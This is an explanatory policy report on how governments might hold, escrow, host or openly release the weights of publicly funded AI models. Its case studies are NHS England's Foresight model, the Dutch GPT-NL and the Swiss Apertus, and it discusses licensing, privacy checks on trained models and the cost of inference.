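# Keeping publicly trained AI model weights in government custody or on public hosting

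## What is proposed, and what holding a model's weights allows

Several governments provide state compute, meaning computing power that AI developers can use to train models for free or below the market price. In *Computing Commons*, a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Davies and Vipra (2025) sort these schemes into four types: general-purpose national supercomputers, machines that a government builds specifically for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and vouchers or subsidies for renting chips from commercial firms.

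A government that provides compute in return for commitments, such as safety tests or cheap access for hospitals, can threaten to cut off the machines if the developer doesn't comply. The threat works only while the developer needs the machines. When training ends, the developer can take the finished model and leave. One proposal is to keep the finished model on government-operated machines. Another is to require the developer to deposit a copy with a third party, who hands it over if the developer fails or breaks its promises.

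### A model as a file

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by feeding the model text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, adjusting each weight slightly, and repeating this for weeks or months on thousands of processors. Inference means running the finished model, which uses the weights to compute an answer to a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a service with millions of users needs a lot of it in total.

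*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of the most capable models, describes a model's weights as in effect a single computer file, and treats access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model oneself. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers stored in the file, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter, a common precision. That fits on one portable drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under twenty minutes. Rounding each number to fit in half a byte shrinks the file to 35 GB but reduces the model's quality somewhat.

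*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with people in 14 open model projects, reports that Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, used 800,000 hours of processor time to train its publicly funded model Teuken-7B, and more for experiments. The model's seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to about 14 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

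Once a developer holds a model's weights, the state can't directly enforce the conditions it attached to its compute, because a developer who loses access can run the model elsewhere. This limits the approach in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute providers could enforce AI rules on both training and running models by restricting customers who break them. A 140 GB model needs at least two processors with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, and commercial clouds rent those by the hour. The state can still sue for breach, demand its money back or refuse the next application, but these remedies are slower and deter only a developer who has assets to lose or wants more state compute.

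### Four arrangements

All of that assumes the developer may carry the file away. Under *exclusive custody*, the only usable copy of the weights stays on infrastructure that the state controls, and the developer and its customers send questions to the machines and receive answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting models from theft, gives an idea of what a strict version would involve. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", networks with no direct connection to the outside, each inside a single physical facility. Training and inference both happen within the enclave. Code can enter and answers can leave, but a cap on outgoing bandwidth keeps the weights in because they are much larger than the answers. At one megabit per second, for example, the 140 GB file would take about thirteen days to leak out. These restrictions are meant to stop thieves from removing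 the file, but they would also stop the developer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar design for a different purpose, to monitor how people use a model. This requires monitoring every running copy, so the paper would confine the weights to a handful of known data centres. It also concedes that security good enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to build. A single copy outside those data centres would end exclusive custody.

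An *escrow deposit* is much less demanding. The developer gives a copy of the weights to a third party, the escrow agent, and keeps using its own. The agent hands over the deposited copy only after a release event the parties agreed on in advance, such as insolvency or breach of contract.

*Public hosting* means running a model as a service on publicly operated or publicly funded machines, so that people can use it without holding the weights. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that institutions accountable to the public should host and maintain models, because published weights alone are "inert" when most people lack the hardware and engineers to run a large model. Public hosting does not determine who else has a copy of the weights. A public host could serve a model that anyone can download, one that its developer also sells, or one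 in exclusive custody.

The last arrangement, *open release*, means publishing the weights for download. It is the arrangement that publicly funded developers tend to defend. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewees from the National Library of Norway and Fraunhofer IAIS both say they release their work because the public paid for it. Nobody can undo an open release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), other people can then retrain the model for another purpose, strip out its safety mechanisms, build it into other software and pass the result on, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

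### Owner, operator, key-holder, licensee

Four different parties may be said to hold a model's weights. The owner has whatever legal rights exist in the weights. The operator runs the machines that store them. If the file is encrypted, a key holder has the decryption key, without which the file is useless. A licensee has permission to use the model on stated terms. For example, a company could own a model that a national laboratory operates, while a regulator holds the key and a hospital is the licensee.

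Ownership gets the most political attention of these roles but may matter least for custody. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025), a white paper from a German foundation, compares several programmes for publicly accountable AI. One, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for both public ownership and public operation. Another, from the Public AI Network, calls for permanently guaranteed public control, which the Network does not think necessarily requires public ownership. Custody fits the Network's view, because the developer can still own a model that it cannot remove. A government can also own part of a developer without holding its models' weights. CTV News reported in 2026 on proposals for such stakes in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders advocates a 50 per cent government stake in the big AI companies. OpenAI executives have proposed a structure under which leading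 firms would allot five per cent of their equity, which would not give a shareholder the power to switch off a server.

Who runs the machines depends on how the state supplies the compute. When a government subsidises the rental of commercial chips through vouchers, a private firm runs them, and Davies and Vipra observe that this leaves public institutions with less control over both the infrastructure and its use. For the government to have exclusive custody of the weights under such a scheme, either the weights would have to move to a government machine after training, or the commercial host would have to sign a contract not to release them.

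A state could also let others run the hardware while it controls the key that decrypts the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body decides whether to grant a key for use elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also says that hardware-enforced custody could support promises about deployment that other parties can verify.

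### Three powers

What a government gets from any of this comes down to three powers.

A host can stop a model, ending its use by everyone, including the developer. It can also take milder steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists the host's powers as monitoring, limiting the rate of use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and points out that the host loses all of them over any copy that someone has downloaded.

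Being able to run a model without its developer matters when the developer goes bankrupt, refuses to serve a public body or loses permission to serve it. Baker (2026) gives a recent example in *Europe and Open Source AI*. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks. She takes the episode to show that decisions made outside Europe can cut Europeans off from a service they rely on. Holding the weights would have helped only a government that also had the processors, supporting software, competent staff and a legal right to use the model.

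Whoever holds the weights can inspect the model, which means testing it thoroughly and examining its internal workings. Outside auditors usually work through the developer's own service instead. Tan and colleagues note that the developer may then monitor the auditors' queries or revoke their access, and that the auditors often cannot tell which version of the model they are testing. An inspector with the weights can work without being monitored or cut off by the developer, and knows that the version under test stays the same. The inspector still cannot learn from the weights what data went into training or how the developer adjusted the model afterwards, so a government that wants to check claims about data needs records of these as well.

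| Arrangement | Stop the model's use | Run it without the developer | Inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive custody | Yes, for everyone, while no other usable copy exists | Yes, with the key and a licence | Yes, with the key and the owner's consent or a contractual right |
| Escrow deposit | No: the developer's own copy keeps running | Yes, but only after a release event | Yes after a release event; before it, only if the agreement allows |
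| Public hosting | Only the public service | Yes, while the host keeps a copy and a licence | Usually, within the terms of the licence |
| Open release | No | Yes, and so can anyone with the hardware | Yes, and so can anyone |

Escrow lets the state run and inspect a deposited copy of a model, but gives it no control over the copy on the developer's own machines. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an early relative of this idea that has the same limit. A public data trust would verify how a developer trained a model, then send a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file) to the developer's cloud provider. The provider would refuse to run a model with a different fingerprint. It can enforce this because it owns the machines, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* acknowledges that the method fails if the developer deploys on its own hardware.

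Encryption similarly changes what custody allows. A government that operates the machines but lacks the key can only shut them down. If the aim is to keep the service running, a deposit with a good release clause may work better than custody of encrypted weights.

### Who has proposed it

Hardly anyone has proposed, at least in those words, that the state take exclusive custody or escrow of a model's weights in return for compute, though the parts of such a proposal exist separately. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) puts the provision of compute under "access", and model theft and shared governance of models under "security". It does not list the case of a compute provider that keeps the resulting model. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, sets out the federal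 government's options, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, staged release, and subsidies and procurement rules that favour openness. These options all concern who may receive the weights, and none has the government hold them.

Writers on public compute discuss conditions for its use, and they mostly want the trained models released. Davies and Vipra suggest that facilities might require users to publish their findings and share trained models, while still letting them build commercial products, but they judge the specific mechanisms "underdeveloped". Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, would make a minimum standard of openness a condition of public funding and give more compute to projects that exceed it.

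Baker says that publicly funded assets need protection against acquisition or restructuring, which is close to the worry behind custody. Her example is MySQL, an open-source database whose owner sold it to a larger company that Oracle then bought. The founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they took the published code and continued it as MariaDB under a separate foundation. They could do this because the code was already public. If a developer keeps its weights private, nobody else has a copy to continue from, and a deposit would provide one. Baker looks to foundations and similar bodies to protect public assets and does not propose a deposit.

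*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that users need protection from the host. It recommends contractual safeguards on data and model weights so that public compute facilities do not lock users in or extract their data.

No government appears to require exclusive custody or an escrow deposit in return for compute, though the evidence is fairly weak because it rests on the lack of reported examples. Davies and Vipra include neither among the conditions they suggest. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reviews schemes in the United States, China and the European Union, and the only condition on companies it reports is a European duty to publish results. Surveys like this could easily miss a clause in an individual grant agreement, but a general requirement in a large national programme would probably have attracted comment.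 The working examples of custody come from governments that had other reasons for keeping a model in place, such as the confidentiality of patient records.

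## Foresight: a model confined to the NHS's secure environment

Foresight is a model that predicts what will happen to a patient next. Researchers trained one version on the health records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. NHS England, the body that runs the National Health Service there, says that version stays in the secure data environment where they trained it. Approved researchers work on sensitive data in this environment, and nothing leaves without a check. This is probably the closest existing case to exclusive custody.

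### What the researchers built

Foresight learns from medical events much as a language model learns from text. The researchers arrange the events in each patient's record, such as vaccinations, diagnoses, hospital admissions and new drugs, in date order and train the model to predict each entry from the ones before it. The trained model can then generate a likely continuation of a new patient's history. *Foresight-SDE*, a project poster, lists intended applications, including forecasting demand for services and identifying high-risk patients.

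NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The project's own slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give about 8 billion events from eight datasets, while its poster gives 13 billion events and only 51 million patients. These figures may describe different versions of the data.

*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project used Llama 2, whose weights Meta publishes for download. Meta gained no access to patient data. The poster describes a vocabulary of 40,000 diagnoses, operations, medications and so on, whereas Llama 2's consists of words and fragments of words, so the team may have taken only Llama 2's design and trained it from scratch. Either way, the starting point was public, and the secure environment confines what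 training on patient records added.

Chris Tomlinson of University College London (UCL) and Richard Dobson of both UCL and King's College London led the research, and no company stood to sell the result. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) lists the funders as the NHS AI Lab, three public research funders and Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charitable company that promotes research on health records.

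Amazon Web Services and the data-processing firm Databricks supplied the computing power. With their support, the team set up the environment's first cluster with multiple GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, according to the project's poster. NHS England states that the companies could not access the raw data, the model or any outputs, though outsiders have to rely on its word for this. According to the project's slides, the companies also had no influence over the research questions. A government body can therefore keep custody of a model on privately supplied machines, provided the people who maintain the machines can't read what is on them.

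### Who gets in and what gets out

Researchers first need permission for a project. NHS England had a data sharing agreement with a consortium of universities and other bodies. HDR UK's British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had brought the consortium together to study Covid-19 and heart disease. The consortium itself approved individual projects under this agreement. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) quotes the consortium's rules, under which an approvals board decided on each proposal, on average within a month. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, wrote this document as a complaint to the data protection regulator.

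Approved researchers then work inside the environment, where they can analyse the records but can't take them away. NHS England applies the same rule to the trained model, which "remains within the SDE [secure data environment] at all times". According to the project's slides, the model's predictions must also stay there and can be used only for the purposes of the same data sharing agreement. These terms are stricter than exclusive custody requires. A company whose model was held on government machines would still expect to sell its outputs, but no hospital could have used Foresight's predictions to treat patients.

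NHS England told Digital Health News that results can leave the secure environment only after a member of NHS staff has checked that nobody could use them to identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Specialists call this an egress check. It is fairly routine for most research. The researcher asks to release a table or chart, and the checker looks for figures that describe only a few people.

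According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), Foresight's researchers had not asked for any outputs to be checked before the project stopped, so the 2026 preprint about the project contains none. medConfidential is openly hostile to the project, but it fairly asks what the researchers based their public claims about the model's potential on if no results had come out. As medConfidential understood in July 2025, the model was in a locked folder inside the environment, and NHS England was refusing any request to take it out.

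### Why a model is harder to check than a table

Model weights may contain a patient's history, but nobody can find it by reading through several gigabytes of them, as a checker can with a table. Training adjusts a model to predict its training data well, and one way to predict an unusual record is to memorise it.

Removing names doesn't prevent this. NHS England replaces each person's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym, but the rest of the record stays intact. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, and the pseudonym links them to every diagnosis she has had. A relative who knew those dates could enter them into a model like Foresight and see what it generated next. If the model had memorised her record, its output might include a real psychiatric diagnosis or an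 abortion.

Whether Foresight would do this is unknown. According to medConfidential, the researchers had not assessed how they would prove that the model contained no personal data. The risk is greatest for people whose medical histories are unlike anyone else's, and NHS England gives the study of rare diseases as one of the main reasons for using the whole population's records.

Removing names isn't legally enough either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts data with pseudonyms as personal data in its guidance. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, called the records "anonymised" when he welcomed the project, though. If someone can recover a patient's details from the weights, a copy of the model may amount to a copy of personal data.

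GRAIMATTER, a British project with public research funding, worked on this problem before Foresight became public. It found that secure environments lacked mature procedures for checking trained models that users wanted to take out, and it tested models by attacking them. In September 2022 it published recommendations for handling such requests.

GRAIMATTER focused on two kinds of attack. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has someone's record and tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. This can work because models tend to give more confident predictions for examples they were trained on. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker has part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest.

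Learning that someone is in Foresight's training data would reveal little, since nearly everyone in England is, but a successful membership inference attack would still be a sign that the model had memorised records. Attribute inference, as in the example of the woman with three children, is the more serious threat.

The recommended controls begin before training. Researchers should tell the environment's staff early on that they hope to release a model, so that together they can choose a type of model and settings that make memorisation less likely. Some types are unsuitable from the start. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, compares each new case with stored training records, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records. After training, staff should run simulated attacks on the model before deciding whether to release it.

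SACRO, a follow-on project on semi-automated checking of research outputs, turned much of this into software. Its package for models, SACRO-ML, includes modified versions of common model types that warn researchers about risky settings, such as letting a decision tree grow a separate branch for a single patient. For neural networks such as Foresight, it offers training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise to hide any remaining effect. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Another part of the package runs attacks on the finished model and reports how well they worked, but a person still decides whether to release the model.

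These tools can detect leaks but can't rule them out, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. They are also better suited to models that sort patients into a few categories than to generative models, which produce whole medical histories and so give an attacker many more ways to probe them.

medConfidential would avoid the problem by never releasing such models at all. Researchers would test the model inside the environment and take out only what they had learned from it, in a form that doctors could read and challenge. Its comparison is with the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone helped certain Covid patients. This would work well for general findings. It wouldn't help a hospital that wanted a prediction for the patient in front of it, unless NHS England let the hospital send questions to a model running inside and receive the answers.

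### The pause of June 2025

King's College London announced the project on 7 May 2025. NHS England paused it within four weeks, for a reason unrelated to any leak of the model.

The complaint came from a joint committee of the British Medical Association, which is the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for family doctors (GPs). Practices had supplied their patients' records for research on Covid-19. The committee said nobody had told it that the records were being used to train an AI model, and asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. GPs are legally responsible for these records, and the RCGP wanted to be sure that nobody was using them beyond the agreed scope (RCGP, 2025).

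The doctors had some grounds for suspicion. Tomlinson told The Independent (*AI model being trained with NHS data from 57m people*) that the team was predicting Covid outcomes but also testing whether the model could predict the onset of over 1,000 conditions. This arguably helps to establish how well a Covid model works, but it is still far from what a GP would have understood by Covid research in 2020.

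NHS England replied that a professional advisory group, which includes GPs' representatives, had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The group seems to have reviewed the agreement but not Foresight. The reviews medConfidential found in the official minutes date from June 2020 and July 2021, before the project began in 2023.

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer carried out a review, according to its statement to Pulse for *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. It also went further than the committee had asked by telling the researchers that they could start no new projects under the agreement, according to the June minutes of its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), a panel with independent members that advises on access to records. Projects already awaiting approval would go to the panel for advice. medConfidential's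 reading of the later minutes is that the panel did not support most of them.

It is less clear what the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did. The BMJ's *NHS England faces investigation over granting Foresight access to GP patient data* (2025) appeared on 9 June, and medConfidential sent its complaint in July. The ICO evidently corresponded with NHS England about the model, because *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests, records that someone asked for the letters and that the ICO withheld part of them. The ICO does not appear to have published any finding, and medConfidential refers to an investigation report that "seems not to be public".

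There is no public sign that work has resumed. NHS England updated its advisory panel in a confidential session in August 2025, and the minutes omit the update. Its web page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, has a notice that the project is paused. In 2026 medConfidential wrote that nobody had submitted the project for approval. The 2026 preprint describes the work, but the pause appears to have lasted about sixteen months so far.

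### What NHS England could do, and to whom

Foresight is fairly convincing evidence that keeping a model in government custody gives the government the power to stop it. NHS England needed neither a court order nor the researchers' cooperation, and there were no other copies to find. If its review concluded that the GP records should not have been used for training, it would probably have to delete or retrain the model, because there is no reliable way to remove particular people's records from finished weights. NHS England could delete the model and be confident that it was gone, whereas if a developer had its own copy, NHS England would have to rely on the developer's promise to delete it.

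The case is much weaker evidence that custody can bind a company. NHS England kept the model in place to protect patients. It wasn't threatening to withhold the model to make the researchers do something, such as offer cheap access or carry out a safety test. The researchers also had little to lose by commercial standards, because although they lost time and results they could have published, they had no customers waiting for the service and no investors to answer to. The case doesn't show how a firm would react if its only product were held in custody.

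A firm would notice, though, that the model was out of use for over a year because of a complaint largely about how a public body and the consortium had handled data before the model existed. A dispute like this could have affected even a developer that had kept every promise.

NHS England, the custodian, was also in an awkward position, because it had allowed the records into the environment and its own data protection officer then reviewed whether that was proper. medConfidential objected that the review began with the narrowest possible question and avoided NHS England's own policies. Strict control over what left the environment did not settle whether the data should have been used for this purpose.

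### What already exists outside

The environment holds one set of weights, but the method was public before the national project began. *Foresight* (2022) describes the whole pipeline: software to retrieve patients' records, a tool that turns doctors' free text into standard medical concepts, the predictive model itself and a web application for using it. The researchers trained and tested that earlier version on records from two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, and on MIMIC-III, a publicly available dataset from an American hospital's critical care units.

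The earlier version had also produced results that others could examine. HDR UK's *New AI tool may offer insights into patients’ future health* describes a test in which five clinicians wrote 34 imaginary patient histories. Where all five agreed on the forecast event, they judged 93 per cent of the model's predictions relevant. The test was small, and a relevant prediction can still be wrong. One of the researchers added that the model could be extended to more hospitals with little or no modification.

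Other groups have built similar models from patient records, including BEHRT, Med-BERT, TransformerEHR and ETHOS (Real World Data Science, *NHS foundation AI*, 2025). Anyone with enough patient records, processors and skill could train a model comparable to Foresight, even if NHS England keeps Foresight's weights in its custody.

The researchers have no other source for the combined records of 57 million people. Dobson and Tomlinson want to add clinicians' notes, blood tests, scans and older records, and much of that would need NHS England's permission. This dependence on data probably gives NHS England more influence over the researchers than the locked folder does, and it would continue even if they had a copy of the model outside the secure environment. A company that trains on text from the web and takes only computing power from the state would not depend on its host for data.

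## GPT-NL and Apertus: weights licensed on request and weights published

Most language models contain nothing as sensitive as patient records, so a public institution that trains one has to decide who else may have the weights. Dutch institutions trained GPT-NL on their national supercomputer and license the weights to organisations that ask for them. Swiss institutions trained Apertus on theirs and published the weights for anyone to download.

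### Who may have GPT-NL

Three public bodies are building GPT-NL, a model for Dutch and English: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. According to TNO's project page, *GPT‑NL*, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency funds the project with €13.5 million on behalf of the economics ministry. The team trained the model between June and December 2025 on Snellius, the national supercomputer, which SURF runs. The model has 26 billion parameters, according to the project's slides, GPT-NL (2026). At two bytes each, they take up 52 GB and fit in the memory of a single 80 GB processor.

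The team trains only on text that it has explicit permission to use, including the archives of most big Dutch newspapers, obtained through NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of commercial news publishers. An earlier set of slides, GPT-NL (2025), explains that the project couldn't afford to pay for such archives in advance, so it promised the data owners half of the revenue from commercial licences instead. An open release would probably have left little revenue to share.

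TNO gives a different reason for its "controlled licence". It wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell users about changes, for example when a data owner withdraws. The licence applies only to the weights. TNO publishes the source code for anyone to use, along with detailed information about the training data.

Only organisations can apply. UKB (2025), a consortium of Dutch university libraries that considered supplying training material, says the project's brief is to offer the model to companies and give it free to non-commercial users such as university researchers. Private individuals won't get it, according to a news agency report published by Welingelichte Kringen, *Overheidsinstanties gaan proefdraaien met Nederlands AI-model*.

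Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the subsidy's terms require the fees to recover the model's running costs. If researchers pay nothing, companies and public bodies have to cover all of those costs. Under the 2025 plan the project keeps only half of its commercial licence revenue, so it would need €2 million in fees to cover running costs of €1 million a year. The team had not set a final price when the pilots began.

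GPT-NL's first users were mostly public bodies. Of the five pilots that started in February 2026, the interior ministry paid for three, including a test of the model in Gem, a chatbot that almost thirty municipalities use. TNO and the NFI ran the other two. KB, the national library, began its own study in June and expected a public version of the model at the end of the year. By November the newspaper publisher DPG Media was also testing the model.

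### What TNO can do about a copy it has handed over

GPT-NL appeals to many customers because they can install it on their own machines. TNO's page for prospective customers, *GPT-NL*, recommends the model for classified and confidential documents because it runs on the customer's premises or in a private cloud. TNO therefore never receives the documents and can't see what the customer does with the model.

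If a customer breaks the terms, TNO can end the licence, withhold updates and support, or sue, but it has to find out about the breach first, and the customer's copy keeps running in the meantime. If someone at a customer leaked the weights, TNO would have no contract with the people who downloaded them.

The licence may still work quite well with the customers TNO has in mind, such as ministries, security services and large financial institutions. They have reputations to protect and legal departments, and several of them want GPT-NL because it keeps them within the law. A small company with few assets would have less reason to comply with the licence.

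TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains, under the heading "Hotel California", why the team dropped an early plan to let data providers join and leave whenever they liked. Retraining the model after each departure would have taken too much computing power. TNO knows who its customers are, but it would also have had to make sure that every one of them switched to the latest version.

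If a provider leaves now, either TNO takes measures to keep the provider's content out of the model's answers, or the provider keeps receiving payment until a new version comes out. If TNO uses a filter, customers who run their own copies would have to install it. Payment doesn't depend on customers' cooperation but, like a filter, it leaves the content in the model.

A hosted service would avoid most of these difficulties, because the host could replace the model for all its users on the same day or cut off a customer who broke the terms. TNO is working on such a service and says it may distribute the model through hosting providers. But it plans to offer the hosted version alongside the professional licence, so a customer who wanted to avoid this control could hold a copy instead. TNO would have trouble distinguishing that customer from one who held a copy because it had a good reason for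 secrecy.

### How well GPT-NL performs

The threat of losing a licence matters only to customers who would find the model hard to replace, and GPT-NL's early test results suggest that many could replace it fairly easily.

The developers set a modest target of at least matching Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, or GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. TNO says that GPT-NL already beats older models of that kind at some tasks, such as summarising. According to the 2026 slides, it also summarises better than OLMo 2, an American model whose developers publish its weights and training data. Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, was more cautious in a talk described in IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), saying that the model summarised well but needed more work on simplifying text and could struggle without clear input.

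In June 2026 the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's best models started an argument in the Netherlands about whether GPT-NL could serve as a substitute. Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, wrote a blog post about scores that TNO had quietly published in a technical document. *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, summarises his findings. He compared GPT-NL with Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and the more recent European model Mistral Small 3.2 on Dutch tests of grammar, reading comprehension, factual knowledge and summarising. At least two of the three other models beat GPT-NL on every test, and on factual knowledge it did barely better than random guessing.

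The Wolters Kluwer post also compares GPT-NL with the smaller version of Apertus, which has 8 billion parameters and no special training in Dutch. Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four tests with less than a third as many parameters. It scored 41 on factual knowledge, on a scale where 0 is the result of guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

Wolters Kluwer blames the training data. European copyright law lets developers train on text from the web unless the owner has opted out. Apertus's developers used such text but removed anything whose owner had opted out, even if the owner did so after the text was collected. GPT-NL's developers refused on principle to use crawled web text, and also left out Wikipedia. Wolters Kluwer concedes that this isn't a controlled experiment, since Apertus was also trained on more text and differs in other ways.

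GPT-NL's scores date from before the team trained the model to follow instructions, which could matter a lot for summarising. In an example from the project's slides, a raw model, one without this training, is asked when *The Godfather* came out. It answers "1972 1974 1976 1978" and keeps listing years. The lack of training may be part of why TNO's claims about summaries differ so sharply from Rijgersberg's comparison. It doesn't explain why GPT-NL did worse than Apertus, because the Apertus scores also come from the raw model.

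Outsiders can't download GPT-NL, so they can't settle the question by testing it. As of June, nobody with access had described its performance on the record. Apertus is open for anyone to test, and the post took most of its scores from a public leaderboard. GPT-NL's controlled licence therefore makes it harder for its developers to answer their critics and for customers to know what they would be paying for.

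### Apertus and open release

Two Swiss universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on the centre's machine, Alps. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The weights carry the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model without paying. The centre was both a developer of the model and the operator of the machine, unlike in schemes where a government requires the winners of computing prizes to publish their models.

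Other publicly funded developers in Europe have made the same choice. In December 2026 the consortium OpenEuroLLM published the weights, training code, logs and much of the training data of its model Prelude 9B, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

The Apache licence is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. If a copyright owner objects to the use of their text in Apertus, the developers can train a new version without it, but they can't make anyone switch. TNO has the same problem, but with at most a few dozen customers, and it can write to them. Apertus's developers can't know everyone who has a copy, because the licence lets users pass the model on.

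Supporters of open release generally accept this loss of control. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July 2026 opposing broad restrictions on open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that the signatories acknowledged that developers have less control over a model once they release it, and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

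Anyone with the hardware can offer Apertus as a service without asking the developers. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to business customers on machines in Switzerland. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility offers it to the public through a website and relies on computing time donated by partner organisations. The developers have no more power over these two services than over any other user.

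### Why published weights still need a host

The smaller Apertus model can run on a good laptop if each parameter takes half a byte, which shrinks its file to 4 GB. Few schools or charities have any of the things needed to run the larger model. Its 140 GB file requires at least two expensive data-centre processors, and its users also need software to manage many requests at once, someone to fix the service when it breaks, and usually extra tools such as web search.

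Joshua Tan and colleagues argue that public institutions should provide inference for open models. Governments and research funders sometimes pay to train an open model, but they rarely pay for inference afterwards. Users then depend on a handful of commercial hosts. Their questions and their ratings of the answers are scattered among these companies, so the model's developers learn little from them. A public host could collect this data with users' permission and use it to improve the model. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which is behind the inference service that offers Apertus, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether public inference is needed.

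One objection to a public hosting service is that several companies already run open models cheaply, and a public service might only add bureaucracy. Tan and colleagues reply that hosts can change their terms and that Meta can revoke its licence for Llama. This argument is weaker for Apertus, since its licence is irrevocable and another host can load the same weights if one stops offering the model.

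A better argument is that commercial hosts have little reason to keep a rarely used model available. Tan and colleagues report that users downloaded Llama 3.1 8B about six million times a month in spring 2025, compared with 29,000 times for OLMo 2 7B. Some countries may still want a little-used model for their own language, as Sweden did with GPT-SW3, which covers Swedish and other Nordic languages.

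A sceptic can cite the download figures and ask why taxpayers should run a model that so few people choose. Tan and colleagues answer that access to a good private chatbot doesn't give the public any say in how it works, and that the company can withdraw it. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 bears out the second point, but it is a stronger case for keeping a public service in reserve than for building one to compete with ChatGPT.

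Tan and colleagues also respond to the criticism that governments are bad at running technology, citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as public successes. Unlike a public chatbot, none of these had to keep up with private rivals that release a better product every few months. They also admit that Meta and other companies would benefit if the public paid for inference on those companies' open models.

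### What public hosting would cost

The cost depends mainly on how many people use the service. A server with four 80 GB processors can run the larger Apertus model, with room for the working memory each conversation needs. At €3 per processor-hour, a plausible commercial rate, the server costs about €105,000 a year.

The number of people the server can support is less certain. If it produces 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second across all its users, and an average answer takes 500 tokens, it could give two answers a second. If it averages a quarter of that capacity because demand varies during the day, it would give about 43,000 answers a day, at roughly two thirds of a cent each. That would serve 4,300 people who ask ten questions a day.

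For comparison, GPT-NL's training used 88 processors for three passes through the data of about a month and a half each, according to the project's slides, or roughly 290,000 processor-hours. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 88 processors in one place but more than 200 four-processor machines in others.

| Use | Processor-hours | Cost at €3 per hour |
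|---|---|---|
| Main training of GPT-NL | 290,000, once | €0.9 million |
| Apertus 70B for 4,300 daily users (1 server) | 35,000 a year | €0.1 million a year |
| Apertus 70B for 100,000 daily users (24 servers) | 840,000 a year | €2.5 million a year |
| Apertus 70B for 1 million daily users (232 servers) | 8.1 million a year | €24 million a year |

The estimate depends most on the assumed speed. A busy, well-run service can answer many people at once and might get four times as many tokens from each server, which would cut the bill for a million users to about €6 million. The table also leaves out staff costs. Five engineers at €100,000 each would cost almost five times as much as a single server, so a small service would spend most of its money on staff.

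Even so, a small public service costs far less than the €13.5 million the Dutch government spent on GPT-NL, though a popular one could cost more than that every year. A funder can set a training budget in advance, but the cost of free inference grows with the number of users unless the host limits each person's use. Donated computing time may be enough to start a service, but donors could lose interest just as it became popular.

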